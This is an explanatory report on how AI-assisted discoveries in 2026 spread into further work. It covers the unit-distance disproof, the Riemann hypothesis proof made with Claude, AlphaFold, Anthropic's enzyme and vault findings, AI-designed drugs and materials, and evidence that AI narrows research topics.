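OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, announced on 20 May 2026, led to a wider range of further work. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that, among n points in the plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n.

Grids were the best arrangement anyone had found. *Optimizing explicit unit-distance lower-bound certificates* (Emmerich, 2026) gives the example of a 23-by-23 grid whose neighbouring points are 1/√5 apart. Two points are one unit apart if one is 1 step across and 2 steps up from the other, because 1² + 2² = 5. If equivalent steps in other directions are included, the 529 points form 1,848 pairs one unit apart, or about 3.5 per point.

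A grid has more pairs of points at a given distance if the square of that distance is a sum of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and 1,105 is a sum of two squares in four ways. Such numbers come from multiplying primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, such as 5, 13 and 17. These primes split into two factors if complex numbers are allowed, as in 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and each new prime in the product doubles the number of ways.

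But larger products mean longer distances, so the grid must also grow. Erdős's grids give roughly n^(1 + c/ln ln n) pairs, where c is a constant. The c/ln ln n term shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős believed that no arrangement could do fundamentally better.

OpenAI's model kept the set of primes fixed and enlarged the number system instead. Mathematicians enlarge the ordinary fractions by adding solutions of equations, such as √5, and measure the size of the result by its degree, which is 2 for √5. In a system of degree d, a suitable prime splits into d parts, and each part gives its own doubling. The points now form a grid in many dimensions, and a projection maps them into the plane.

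Suppose a system of degree d gives n = 1,000^d points, and the doublings, after all losses, provide 2^d pairs per point. Since 2 is about 1,000^0.1, each point belongs to about n^0.1 pairs, which makes about n^1.1 pairs in total. The exponent stays at 1.1 however large d becomes, whereas in Erdős's grids it falls toward 1 as the number of points grows. The real exponent is much closer to 1 than in this example, but it doesn't fall toward 1 as d grows either.

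The construction works only if the losses grow at most exponentially with the degree. To ensure this, the model used infinite towers of number systems, whose existence Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had proved in the 1960s. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) simplified the argument to a few pages. In this version, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is still enough to disprove the conjecture.

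### What followed the disproof

Will Sawin, one of the mathematicians who simplified the proof, raised the exponent to 1.014 almost immediately in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). Emmerich, a specialist in optimisation rather than number theory, used a computer to search for a better choice of primes than Sawin's and reached 1.0152. Larger sets of primes gave 1.031, and by late June contributors to an online forum had passed 1.036. The best upper limit is still 4/3, from 1984, so the true exponent remains unknown.

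Other mathematicians applied the method to different questions. One was the sum-product conjecture, which concerns how many different sums and products a set of numbers can form when its members are combined in pairs. The numbers from 1 to 10 give only 19 different sums but 42 products. The ten powers of two from 1 to 512 give 19 products but 55 sums, the most that ten numbers can give. Erdős and Szemerédi's conjecture implies that no large set can have both far fewer sums and far fewer products than the maximum.

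Before the end of May, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) constructed counterexamples to the sum-product conjecture in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*. (This is the mathematician Thomas Bloom, not the economist Nicholas Bloom who measured research productivity.) They multiplied a grid-like set, which has few sums, by a set resembling the powers of two, which has few products, inside number systems of growing degree. For the resulting sets of N numbers, the number of sums and the number of products both stay below about N^1.9999991, while the conjecture required at least one of them to have an exponent approaching 2. The OpenAI result had prompted them to try such number systems, but the proof was almost entirely human work, with one short lemma contributed by GPT-5.5 Pro.

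*Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem* (Pohoata, 2026) disproved a related conjecture about how few values a formula such as x + y + (x − y)² can take. *Congruent copies of finite patterns in planar point sets* (Bhattacharya and Goenka, 2026) extended the disproof from pairs of points to any finite pattern, such as an equilateral triangle. Two experts had earlier asked whether a much weaker version held for every pattern, and thought it probably failed for most.

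*The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances* (Lee, Pohoata and Zhu, 2026) constructs sets of points in which every fairly large subset contains an isosceles triangle, confirming a conjecture Erdős made in 1980. Lee had already used ChatGPT to find a related result by combining OpenAI's towers with a method from *A combinatorial large sieve for Sidon sets, distances, and norm forms* (Croot, Mao and colleagues, 2026). *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) also uses number systems of high degree, but for a different purpose and without the towers.

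Some of these results soon led to others. *Communication complexity of point-line incidences over the reals* (Goh and Hatami, 2026) applied the sum-product construction to a problem in computer science. One person has a line, another has a point, and they want to find out whether the point is on the line while exchanging as few bits as possible. For a certain arrangement of points and lines, a fixed number of bits is enough if they share random numbers and accept a small risk of error. Without randomness, the number of bits must grow in proportion to the length of their inputs.

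The sum-product conjecture remains open for whole numbers, the case that interested Erdős most. In October, Lemley and Chew (2026) proved in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* that the same construction can't produce a counterexample within any single number system, so the whole-number case would need another approach.

Several papers cite the disproof in work on related questions, including *Geometric Sidon Problems* (2026), *Algorithmic exploration of the unit distance problem in the rational plane* (2026) and *On the number of regular simplices in odd dimensions* (2026). Senger (2026), in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, published work mostly done between 2015 and 2021 because the disproof had revived interest. In total, at least fifteen papers had responded to the disproof or cited it by October:

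| What the paper does | Number |
|---|---|
| Simplifies and explains the disproof | 1 |
| Improves the exponent | 2 |
| Uses number systems of high degree on another problem | 5 |
| Extends one of those results or finds its limits | 2 |
| Cites the disproof in other related work | 5 |

About nine of the fifteen contain new results that use the disproof's approach or develop one of the follow-ups. The disproof therefore led to a cascade of at least two further steps in five months. This doesn't give an estimate of the multiplication factor, k, because k is an average over all discoveries and the disproof was one of the most famous AI results of the year. Also, without the disproof, many of the mathematicians would have been solving other problems.

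Sawin found serious obstacles to using the method on two closely related problems, the number of different distances among points in the plane and the unit-distance problem in three dimensions. In both, the losses from using larger number systems appear to outweigh the gains.

### Theorems that depended on the Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the clearest example of a proof that makes conditional theorems unconditional. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. This implies that prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they can be. On 20 November 2026, sooner than most forecasters had expected, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI model Claude.

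Alpöge published the proof as code in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of an argument. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, a day later, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. They also confirmed that it proves the right statement, which Lean can't determine by itself.

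Alpöge's result also covers part of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about related functions. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that it applies to Dirichlet L-functions, which describe how primes are distributed among remainders, for example how many end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Other versions of the hypothesis remain open.

Three older theorems show what mathematicians gained:

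- In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, a standard formula for the number of primes up to x is wrong by less than √x × ln x/(8π) once x reaches 2,657. Up to 10²⁰ there are about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ primes, and the theorem guarantees that the formula is off by less than 1.9 × 10¹⁰.
- Also in 1976, Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, but could guarantee its answers only under the generalised hypothesis. In 2002 three Indian computer scientists found a test that needed no such assumption, so Miller's theorem now adds speed but not a new ability.
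- In 1990 Eric Bach proved, under the generalised hypothesis, that for every odd prime p some number below 2(ln p)² is not the remainder of any perfect square divided by p. Computers need such a number to find square roots in arithmetic with remainders, and they can now search for one without relying on luck.

Other famous theorems are still conditional. In 1967 Christopher Hooley proved a conjecture by Emil Artin about repeating decimals and similar patterns, but his proof assumes the hypothesis for a wider class of functions than Alpöge's result covers.

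The proof made many theorems unconditional at once, but mathematicians had worked them out over many decades and had already used many of them as though they were certain. Counting them as hundreds of new discoveries would therefore greatly exaggerate what the proof added. The gain also can't be repeated, because the same theorems can become unconditional only once.

In computer science, many theorems depend on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It says that a certain kind of puzzle is hard to solve even approximately. For example, a method from the 1990s divides any network into two groups so that the number of links between them is always at least 87.8% of the maximum possible. If the conjecture holds, no efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage, assuming the standard belief that P differs from NP (roughly, that some puzzles are much harder to solve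 than to check). In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra showed that the conjecture would settle the best possible guarantee for a very large family of such problems. A proof of the conjecture therefore settles many questions about what efficient algorithms can't do, but doesn't provide a better algorithm.

### When the assumption is false

Results that depend on an unproven assumption can also lose their support if the assumption is refuted. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a refutation of two standard assumptions in computer science. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, and they simplified and strengthened it.

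The first assumption concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Simple methods take about n² steps, and computer scientists had assumed that no method could lower the exponent. The second concerns finding the shortest route between every pair of n places, where the assumed minimum exponent was 3. The new exponents are 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for shortest routes.

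These improvements are far too small to matter in practice. Ignoring other factors, the new exponent for 3SUM reduces the number of steps by about 1% for a list of a million numbers. It would halve the steps only for a list whose length is a number with more than 376 digits.

The refutation matters because computer scientists had used both assumptions to argue that other problems are hard. One such problem is deciding whether any three of n points lie on a line. A list of distinct numbers can be turned into points by mapping each number a to (a, a³), and three of these points lie on a line exactly when their numbers add up to zero. A fast algorithm for the point problem would therefore also solve this form of 3SUM quickly, so if 3SUM needed n² steps, the point problem would too.

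That argument no longer gives a limit of n², but it still shows that finding the lines much faster than n^1.9992 would also beat the new record for 3SUM. The refutation doesn't automatically provide a faster way to find the lines, because the argument turns a fast method for finding the lines into a fast method for 3SUM, not the reverse.

Some of the connections between shortest routes and other problems run in both directions. In 2010 Vassilevska Williams and Ryan Williams showed that a faster method for shortest routes would also give faster methods for several other problems, such as finding the shortest round trip in a network. The refutation therefore removed the evidence that these problems were hard and also gave faster algorithms for them.

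### Hundreds of results at once

Famous successes don't show how often AI fails. The number theorist Melanie Matchett Wood noted that the unit-distance disproof doesn't show how many times AI had claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI's October 2026 release is more informative on this point because OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and published 372 families of results.

The newsletter Understanding AI counts 706 significant results in the same release. That is compatible with the number of families if a family can contain several related manuscripts, with an average of about 1.9. If each family came from one problem, roughly one problem in eleven produced something worth publishing. OpenAI later corrected the release, so these are not exact counts of correct results.

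The release shows that AI can greatly increase the number of results, but it is weaker evidence that they compound. Daniel Litt, an algebraic geometer, observed in May that the best independent AI mathematics came from working through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. If a model attempts every problem separately, its results may all build on earlier human literature rather than on one another. Results that appear on the same day have also had no time to influence anyone else.

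The Riemann proof can be checked for links to other major AI results. A natural intermediate step would have been the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros stay at least some fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can lie. Press accounts of Alpöge's steps mention other ingredients but not this one. His code's only direct dependency is Mathlib, according to Mint, so it doesn't import any separate AI proof. The argument could still have been influenced by an earlier AI result, in which case the code would contain its own proof of whatever it used.

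Earlier results did influence which problems people attempted. Alpöge wrote that OpenAI's previous work had convinced him that the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, was about to be solved. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he and Tristan Buckmaster posted related results on the day in September when OpenAI announced a solution to one version of the problem. In November they announced a stronger result. The two groups had been working at the same time, so this looks more like competition than one discovery making the next possible.

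### Known tools or new theory

AI's progress may slow once it has tried the useful combinations of existing tools, unless it can also create new theory, which would give it more to combine. The unit-distance disproof mostly used known tools. Nine mathematicians commented on it in Alon and colleagues, and most attributed the success to an unusual combination of knowledge and persistence.

Thomas Bloom explained that people had missed the construction because very few met all the conditions for finding it. Somebody had to spend a long time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, expect other number systems to help, and know enough about towers of such systems to finish the proof.

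Sawin added that the obvious first attempt, replacing Erdős's number system with any other fixed system and letting the grid grow, gives essentially the same result as Erdős's. That gives no reason to try a sequence of ever larger systems. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to find a counterexample using systems of limited degree, without success. He had thought of letting the degree increase, but such constructions are hard to think through and often fail.

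Wood thought the right group of experts could have found the counterexample a month earlier if they had spent as much time looking for one as they later spent studying the AI's proof. But nobody had a reason to assemble that group. On this view, AI's advantage lay in combining fields whose experts seldom work on the same problem. The controlled tests had found little evidence that AI can do this reliably, but the disproof shows that it sometimes can, and extremely well.

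Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who also works on automatic theorem proving, suggested measuring a proof by the number of hints an expert would need to find it. For the unit-distance disproof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, generalise Erdős's grid, and try number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. He guessed that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010 solution of a related distance problem would need many more hints, because it brought surprising new tools into geometry. But he expected AI to produce proofs harder to explain in this way.

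Some mathematicians saw the disproof as more than a search through known methods. Arul Shankar thought it showed that AI models can have original and ingenious ideas and carry them out. Bloom said it had taught mathematicians how much number theory can contribute to geometry, though it had not introduced powerful new geometric tools. The follow-up papers support both points. A combination of known tools can become a new tool, as it did when Bloom and others applied the same approach to sums and products.

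The Riemann hypothesis seemed more likely to require new theory. In March 2026 Terence Tao, who co-wrote the paper on primitive sets, said that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge's description suggests a new connection. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials replace whole numbers.

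Stepanov's method constructs a polynomial that has every solution of an equation as a repeated root. A polynomial can't have more roots, counting repeats, than its degree, so this limits the number of solutions. To show that the roots are repeated, Stepanov used derivatives, which have no direct equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute in a chain of transformations called theta lifts. *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Claude suggested how long the chain should be.

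HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) also describes the proof as a combination of existing methods. Serious work began on 6 October, the decisive combination came on 15 November, and the generalised version followed a day later. But Alpöge warned that his summary of Claude's parts of the proof might make no sense, because he had not yet mastered the mathematics. The proof could therefore contain new theory that nobody has recognised.

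Héctor Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, expects that a proof people understand will complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics. He compared it to the Rosetta Stone in International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. If he is right, the method could eventually matter more than the conditional theorems.

### Seventeen million lines

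Before others can use the method, they have to find it in the code. The proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. According to HeadTopics, one independent program checked it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 working days just to read it.

The unit-distance disproof shows how much a short explanation helps. Alon and colleagues condensed it to a few pages that anyone with a graduate course in number theory can follow. They also found that the model's argument was more complicated than necessary. It used several primes and had to balance their number against the size of the number system, but Sawin noticed that one prime was enough. The sum-product paper appeared within days. In July, Tao was still explaining the constructions in simpler terms on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026).

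People can use the Riemann theorem without understanding its proof. Any theorem that assumed the Riemann hypothesis is now unconditional if its assumption matches what the Lean code proves, and other Lean users can build on the result directly. HeadTopics reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT tested this by using the proof to establish statements equivalent to the hypothesis. In the first two weeks, the main follow-up was checks like this and attempts to explain the proof, including a draft by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo. New results based on the method will probably take longer.

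According to Understanding AI, mathematicians are likely to spend months studying the proof. It also reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, had written a 900-page draft of a different proof, which other mathematicians are still examining. If Masullo's proof is correct, people might have reached the result at about the same time without Claude, and his method may be easier to learn from.

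AI could shorten the delay by finding a simpler proof or explaining the existing one. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers are working on shorter explanations, but it is hard to predict how quickly they will succeed. When Alpöge released the code, the only full written version was a machine-generated draft of more than 250,000 pages, which he considered unreadable.

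## AI in the experimental sciences

A program can check a formal mathematical proof, sometimes in minutes, but testing an idea in biology, medicine or materials science requires people to grow cells, make compounds or treat patients. AI can therefore make predictions in these fields much faster than anyone can test them. How far discoveries compound depends partly on how quickly those predictions become results that others can use.

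### Protein shapes from AlphaFold

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold provides the longest record of an AI tool's effects in the experimental sciences. It predicts the shapes of proteins, which are chains of small molecules called amino acids. Each chain folds into a particular shape that affects what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but working out the shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. Since the 1970s, experimenters have published about 130,000 different structures, covering less than 0.1% of known proteins.

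AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures with close to experimental accuracy in a blind contest in late 2020. In July 2021 DeepMind released the program for free, along with 365,000 predicted structures, including those of almost all human proteins. A year later it published free predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, treated the release of the predicted structures as a natural experiment. Experimenters had already solved the structures of about 8% of the 570,000 proteins in a well-documented database, so the predictions added little for those proteins but provided new information about the rest. The two economists compared how fast the number of papers on each group grew between 2017 and 2024, excluding papers that reported structures. They used growth rates because solved proteins had started with 9 to 18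 times as many papers each.

Before AlphaFold, research on proteins with solved structures and research on those without grew at similar rates. Afterwards, papers on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to papers on the solved ones, and by 2024 the difference was 35% to 40%. The relative increase appeared first in studies of what proteins do. From about 2023 it also appeared in studies of how proteins interact and relate to disease, where it was 60% to 100% in 2024.

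For example, Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that Bouncer, a protein on the surface of zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of another protein, Tmem81, which nobody had connected with reproduction. This led the group to propose that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join together to recognise Bouncer, and experiments confirmed it.

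A surge of trivial papers probably doesn't explain the increase, because the biologists who curate the database leave out weak and redundant work. AlphaFold is the most likely cause, because by 2024 papers on previously unsolved proteins cited the main AlphaFold papers about 50% more often than papers on solved proteins did. When Hill and Stein also counted a protein as solved if experimenters had solved a fairly similar one, the increase shrank to between 7% and 17%.

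The result doesn't show how much research AlphaFold added in total. Suppose there are 96 papers on 8 solved proteins (12 each) and 92 papers on 92 unsolved ones (1 each). A 20% rise in papers on unsolved proteins relative to solved ones could mean 18 extra papers on unsolved proteins, or no extra papers at all if about 9 of the 188 shifted from solved proteins to unsolved ones.

### Easier experiments, but not more of them

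Experimenters have continued to publish protein structures at the same rate or slightly faster since AlphaFold's release, although its predictions might have made their experiments unnecessary. AlphaFold can't yet replace all of this work. Even where its confidence score is very high, it puts about 10% of amino acids in the wrong place. It also usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a chemist may need the shape that the protein takes when a drug is attached. Hill and Stein add that some specialists may prefer to keep doing the work they trained for.

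AlphaFold has made one step of X-ray crystallography easier. Researchers can work back from the X-ray pattern to a protein's structure much more quickly if they start from a similar structure, which Max Perutz did not have for haemoglobin. An AlphaFold prediction can now serve as that starting point. Among proteins with no solved relative, the share of structures researchers worked out this way rose by 21 percentage points, from just under half.

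The number of structures did not jump, which suggests that interpretation was not the main obstacle and that crystals, equipment or the number of trained people now limit progress.

The Innovation Growth Lab (2025), a research group, studied AlphaFold using 5 million papers, patents, clinical articles and protein structures. According to Google DeepMind (2025), this analysis suggests that researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more novel experimental structures. The total number of structures could still be flat if novel structures replaced routine ones, or if the laboratories that adopted AlphaFold were already growing. DeepMind supported the study, though the Innovation Growth Lab states that it kept full control of the method. Hill and Stein name no funder in their acknowledgements.

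Neither study found a large effect on medicine so far. In *AI and science are colliding*, the Innovation Growth Lab described the effect on patents, clinical articles and disease research as moderate and mixed. Hill and Stein looked at an early step in drug development, in which chemists test whether small molecules stick to a protein, and found no increase in such tests on the previously unsolved proteins. However, the margin of error was wide, and companies keep many tests secret.

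Hill and Stein doubt that experimenters had already solved the structures of all the proteins that matter for drugs, because an American research programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins and that approved drugs target only about 15% of them. They think a more likely explanation is that a structure is of little use to drug developers until biologists know what the protein does and whether it contributes to a disease. Finding that out takes experiments on cells and animals, which are the bottleneck for now. This research is growing, so drug development may follow.

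AlphaFold is therefore good evidence that an AI tool can make further discoveries possible. As with the cheaper mice, the evidence mainly covers the first step after the tool arrived. It can't show whether the new papers on proteins will lead to still more papers, and the data end before AI agents could do much research by themselves.

### An enzyme system found in 21 hours

In September 2026 Anthropic announced the first discovery from its new biology laboratory. Its scientists had asked Claude to search DNA databases for new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that 949 agent sessions examined 1.9 billion groups of related proteins in 21.5 hours without human input. They sent the scientists 19 reports. In one, an agent that had been reading the DNA next to an unusual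 enzyme wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye".

Ordinary search programs find only the features they are told to look for. People notice oddities that nobody specified, but can't read billions of sequences. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that language models can read that many sequences and still notice such oddities.

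The system comes from jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and 3 to 21 copies of a DNA sequence about 200 letters long. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, though the genes that normally accompany CRISPR are missing. In one phage, short RNAs made from the repeats accounted for up to 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the repeats probably have a function, but Anthropic's scientists don't know what it is. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, or that it acts on these RNAs.

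The system is now roughly where CRISPR was when Francisco Mojica began studying its repeats, about a decade before he found matches that explained them. Larger databases and AI may shorten the wait this time. But Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes Gustavo Sudre of King's College London as saying that most of the work is in getting from an interesting pattern to useful knowledge. Here, that means laboratory experiments on what the enzyme does.

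### The dispute with Copenhagen

A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The group had not published its findings, but it had shared drafts and analyses with Claude while using it for writing and programming. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times, describes messages and other records that seem to show that Claude was extensively involved in his research.

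Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre did not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work, and said he could not prove that any of it had reached the model. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search with more prior knowledge than Anthropic's description suggested. Constantin's account is some evidence against this, since it describes a single research brief followed by 21.5 hours without human input. But the scientists chose the brief and the examples, and they did not publish their exact prompts.

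Anthropic also said it knew of no published description of the system, but parts of it were already public. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* notes that a 2021 paper had described a reverse transcriptase in one jumbo phage and a stretch of noncoding DNA beside it. A company that Mestre had advised filed a patent in 2023 covering the enzymes he had found. Claude's contribution was to recognise the repeats and connect them with the enzyme and its partner gene, which Mestre says his group had done more than a year earlier.

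If Mestre is right, biologists would soon have learned of the system without Claude. The search still appears to have been very fast, since Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months. But the dispute may make scientists more secretive, which would leave fewer people able to build on each discovery. Mestre is ending his projects with Claude, and Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, expects many scientists to hesitate to give unpublished results to AI tools.

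### Faster work in the laboratory

Anthropic's next biological result, in November, shows that AI can speed up some laboratory work as well as searching. It concerns vaults, hollow protein shells that biologists discovered in rat cells in 1986. A human cell can contain thousands of them, but nobody knows what they are for, and mice without them seem healthy.

Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reports that Claude searched 15 billion proteins and found relatives of the main vault protein in 29 large groups of bacteria and in some phages. Anthropic's scientists then put the genes for 44 of these relatives into laboratory bacteria. They could purify 15 of the resulting proteins, and 7 formed vault-like particles. Edward Marcotte, a biochemist at the University of Texas, thought the experiments were the real advance,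 because earlier research had already hinted at such proteins in bacteria.

According to iXBT's *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026), Claude helped cut the time to purify vaults from three days to 90 minutes. It also built a model of their structure from microscope images in 34 hours, a job that normally takes weeks. Some of its other suggestions led to useless experiments. Mestre questioned the independence of this work too, and Anthropic again denied any influence.

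These are large gains on particular steps, but 40 years after the discovery of vaults, nobody has found their function. Leonard Rome, who discovered them and now advises the project, said the new result doesn't reveal it either. He also found it hard to say how much credit belongs to Claude and how much to the company's money.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

Drug developers use AI to choose which protein a drug should act on, to design the molecule, or both. Insilico Medicine did both for rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients that the company and its collaborators published in 2025, people on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. Each of these groups had fewer than 20 people, and the trial was mainly designed to test safety, so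 a larger trial needs to confirm the benefit. Insilico had taken about 18 months to get from a target protein to a candidate drug, and the trial results came about four years after that.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, has got further. In December 2025 Takeda announced that the pill had succeeded in two large final-stage trials. Its designers combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. An approved drug already targeted the same protein, so zasocitinib is good evidence that computers can help design a better molecule for a known target, but not that AI can find the target.

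Other candidates have failed. Recursion, a company that uses AI to interpret images of cells, dropped its treatment for a disease of the brain's blood vessels in 2025 after longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit.

Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the results of AI-discovered molecules up to the end of 2023. The usual rates below come from an industry association's figures for 2011 to 2020:

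| Stage | Main question | AI-discovered molecules that passed | Usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is it safe? | 21 of 24 (88%) | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work in patients? | 4 of 10 (40%) | 29% |

The phase 1 result suggests that AI helps chemists design molecules that people can tolerate. The phase 2 result is much less certain because it covers only ten molecules, so the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 74%. Companies also decide for themselves whether to continue after phase 1, and a small company with few other products may continue with a weak drug.

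If AI raised only the phase 1 success rate, from 52% to 88%, the share of drugs entering trials that reach the market would rise from the usual 7.9% or so to about 13%. But each trial would take as long as before, because patients have to join it, take the drug and wait for the disease to respond.

More recent projects mostly involve earlier stages. Inc. Russia summarises Anthropic's first report on drug development, which covers work with six organisations. For one of them, Claude designed about 35,000 antibody variants in a month, largely by itself. The aim was to treat food allergies by pulling an antibody called IgE off immune cells. In first tests, 20 variants did this, three of them better than a standard drug. The only employee of another small company used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories, and went from an idea for treating muscular dystrophy to promising results in mice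 in under 18 months. Trials in people can't begin before late 2028.

Claude also wrote the first draft of a regulatory document in four hours instead of about three months. Paperwork slows drug development, so AI can shorten the later stages somewhat. But the speed of development still depends mainly on how long it takes to find out whether a drug helps patients. Drugs could fail less often if biologists learned more about which proteins cause disease, but they still lack this knowledge for most of the proteins whose structures AlphaFold newly predicted.

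### Materials that computers proposed

AI has proposed far more new materials than anyone can make. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GNoME project published 2.2 million predicted crystals and calculated that 381,000 of them should be stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures, which supports the accuracy of the predictions but doesn't mean that the predictions led to those materials. In 2024 the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the published list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

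A laboratory at Berkeley tried to remove the next obstacle, making the materials, by using robots. Its A-Lab ran for 17 days in 2023, and its builders first reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds. The following year, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the products was new. Among other problems, the predictions often had different metal atoms in a regular order, but in real crystals these atoms are often mixed at random. Some of the supposedly new materials were probably known compounds with randomly mixed atoms.

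Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystal designs from a description of the desired properties. In 2025 its developers reported a test in which they asked for a material with a resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals and had one of the suggestions made. It measured 169 gigapascals. That result is encouraging because it is within 20% of the target, but the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued that the material matched a compound known since 1972.

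Screening can also lead to a working prototype. Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used AI and physics calculations to narrow 32 million candidate battery materials to 18 in about 80 hours. Chemists then made one that replaces much of the lithium with sodium, and it worked in a prototype battery. Making and testing it took months, and a prototype is still far from a battery that a factory can produce cheaply.

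In all these projects, people or robots still have to make a pure sample, identify it, and test whether it is useful. The dispute over A-Lab shows why identification matters for compounding. If a robot wrongly records a known material as new, AI systems that learn from its data will repeat the mistake.

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was for a while the best-known evidence on AI and materials research. It reported the results of giving an AI tool to randomly chosen groups of scientists at a large company. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who had praised the paper, also disowned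 it. MIT cited student privacy and did not explain what it had found. The paper's figures still appear in older articles and forecasts, but they are not reliable evidence.

### More papers on fewer subjects

In a 2026 *Nature* study of 41.3 million papers across the natural sciences, Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans compared papers that used AI methods with papers that didn't. They used a language model to identify the papers that did.

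Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But the AI papers covered a 4.6% narrower range of subjects. This figure comes from placing papers on a map where similar subjects are close together, then comparing how widely samples of AI and non-AI papers were spread. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

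A tool can help each scientist while reducing the range of topics that scientists study. Suppose ten chemists each study a different reaction and write one paper a year. An AI tool then lets each of them write three, but it works only for the four reactions with plenty of data. They all switch to those four, so the group writes 30 papers a year instead of 10 but covers six fewer reactions.

The 22% drop in engagement matters more for cascades, because follow-up papers still build on the original result but build less on each other. For example, 10 papers that follow up the same result form 45 pairs. If 9 of those pairs would normally have a citation between them, 22% less engagement leaves about 7.

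If a discovery leads to 20 others and none of those leads to any more, the total is 21, counting the first. If it leads to only 2, and each new discovery leads to 2 more, the total is 63 after five steps and still growing. A popular AI method could produce the first pattern if researchers each apply it separately to their own data. The 22% figure is only indirect evidence of this, because it doesn't measure what the later papers led to.

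Productive scientists may also have been the first to adopt AI, so the tripling in papers doesn't show what AI would do for an average scientist. The 4.6% drop is small and comes from comparing samples of similar size, so science as a whole could still cover more subjects than before if AI greatly increases the number of papers. Most of the papers predate the AI agents of 2026.

Many AI methods work best where data are already plentiful, which gives scientists a reason to gather there. AlphaFold instead moved biologists towards proteins that few people had studied, probably because it provided structures for nearly every known protein. This removed one reason for working on the same few. Whether AI narrows research may therefore depend on which tools people build.

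### More output without more progress

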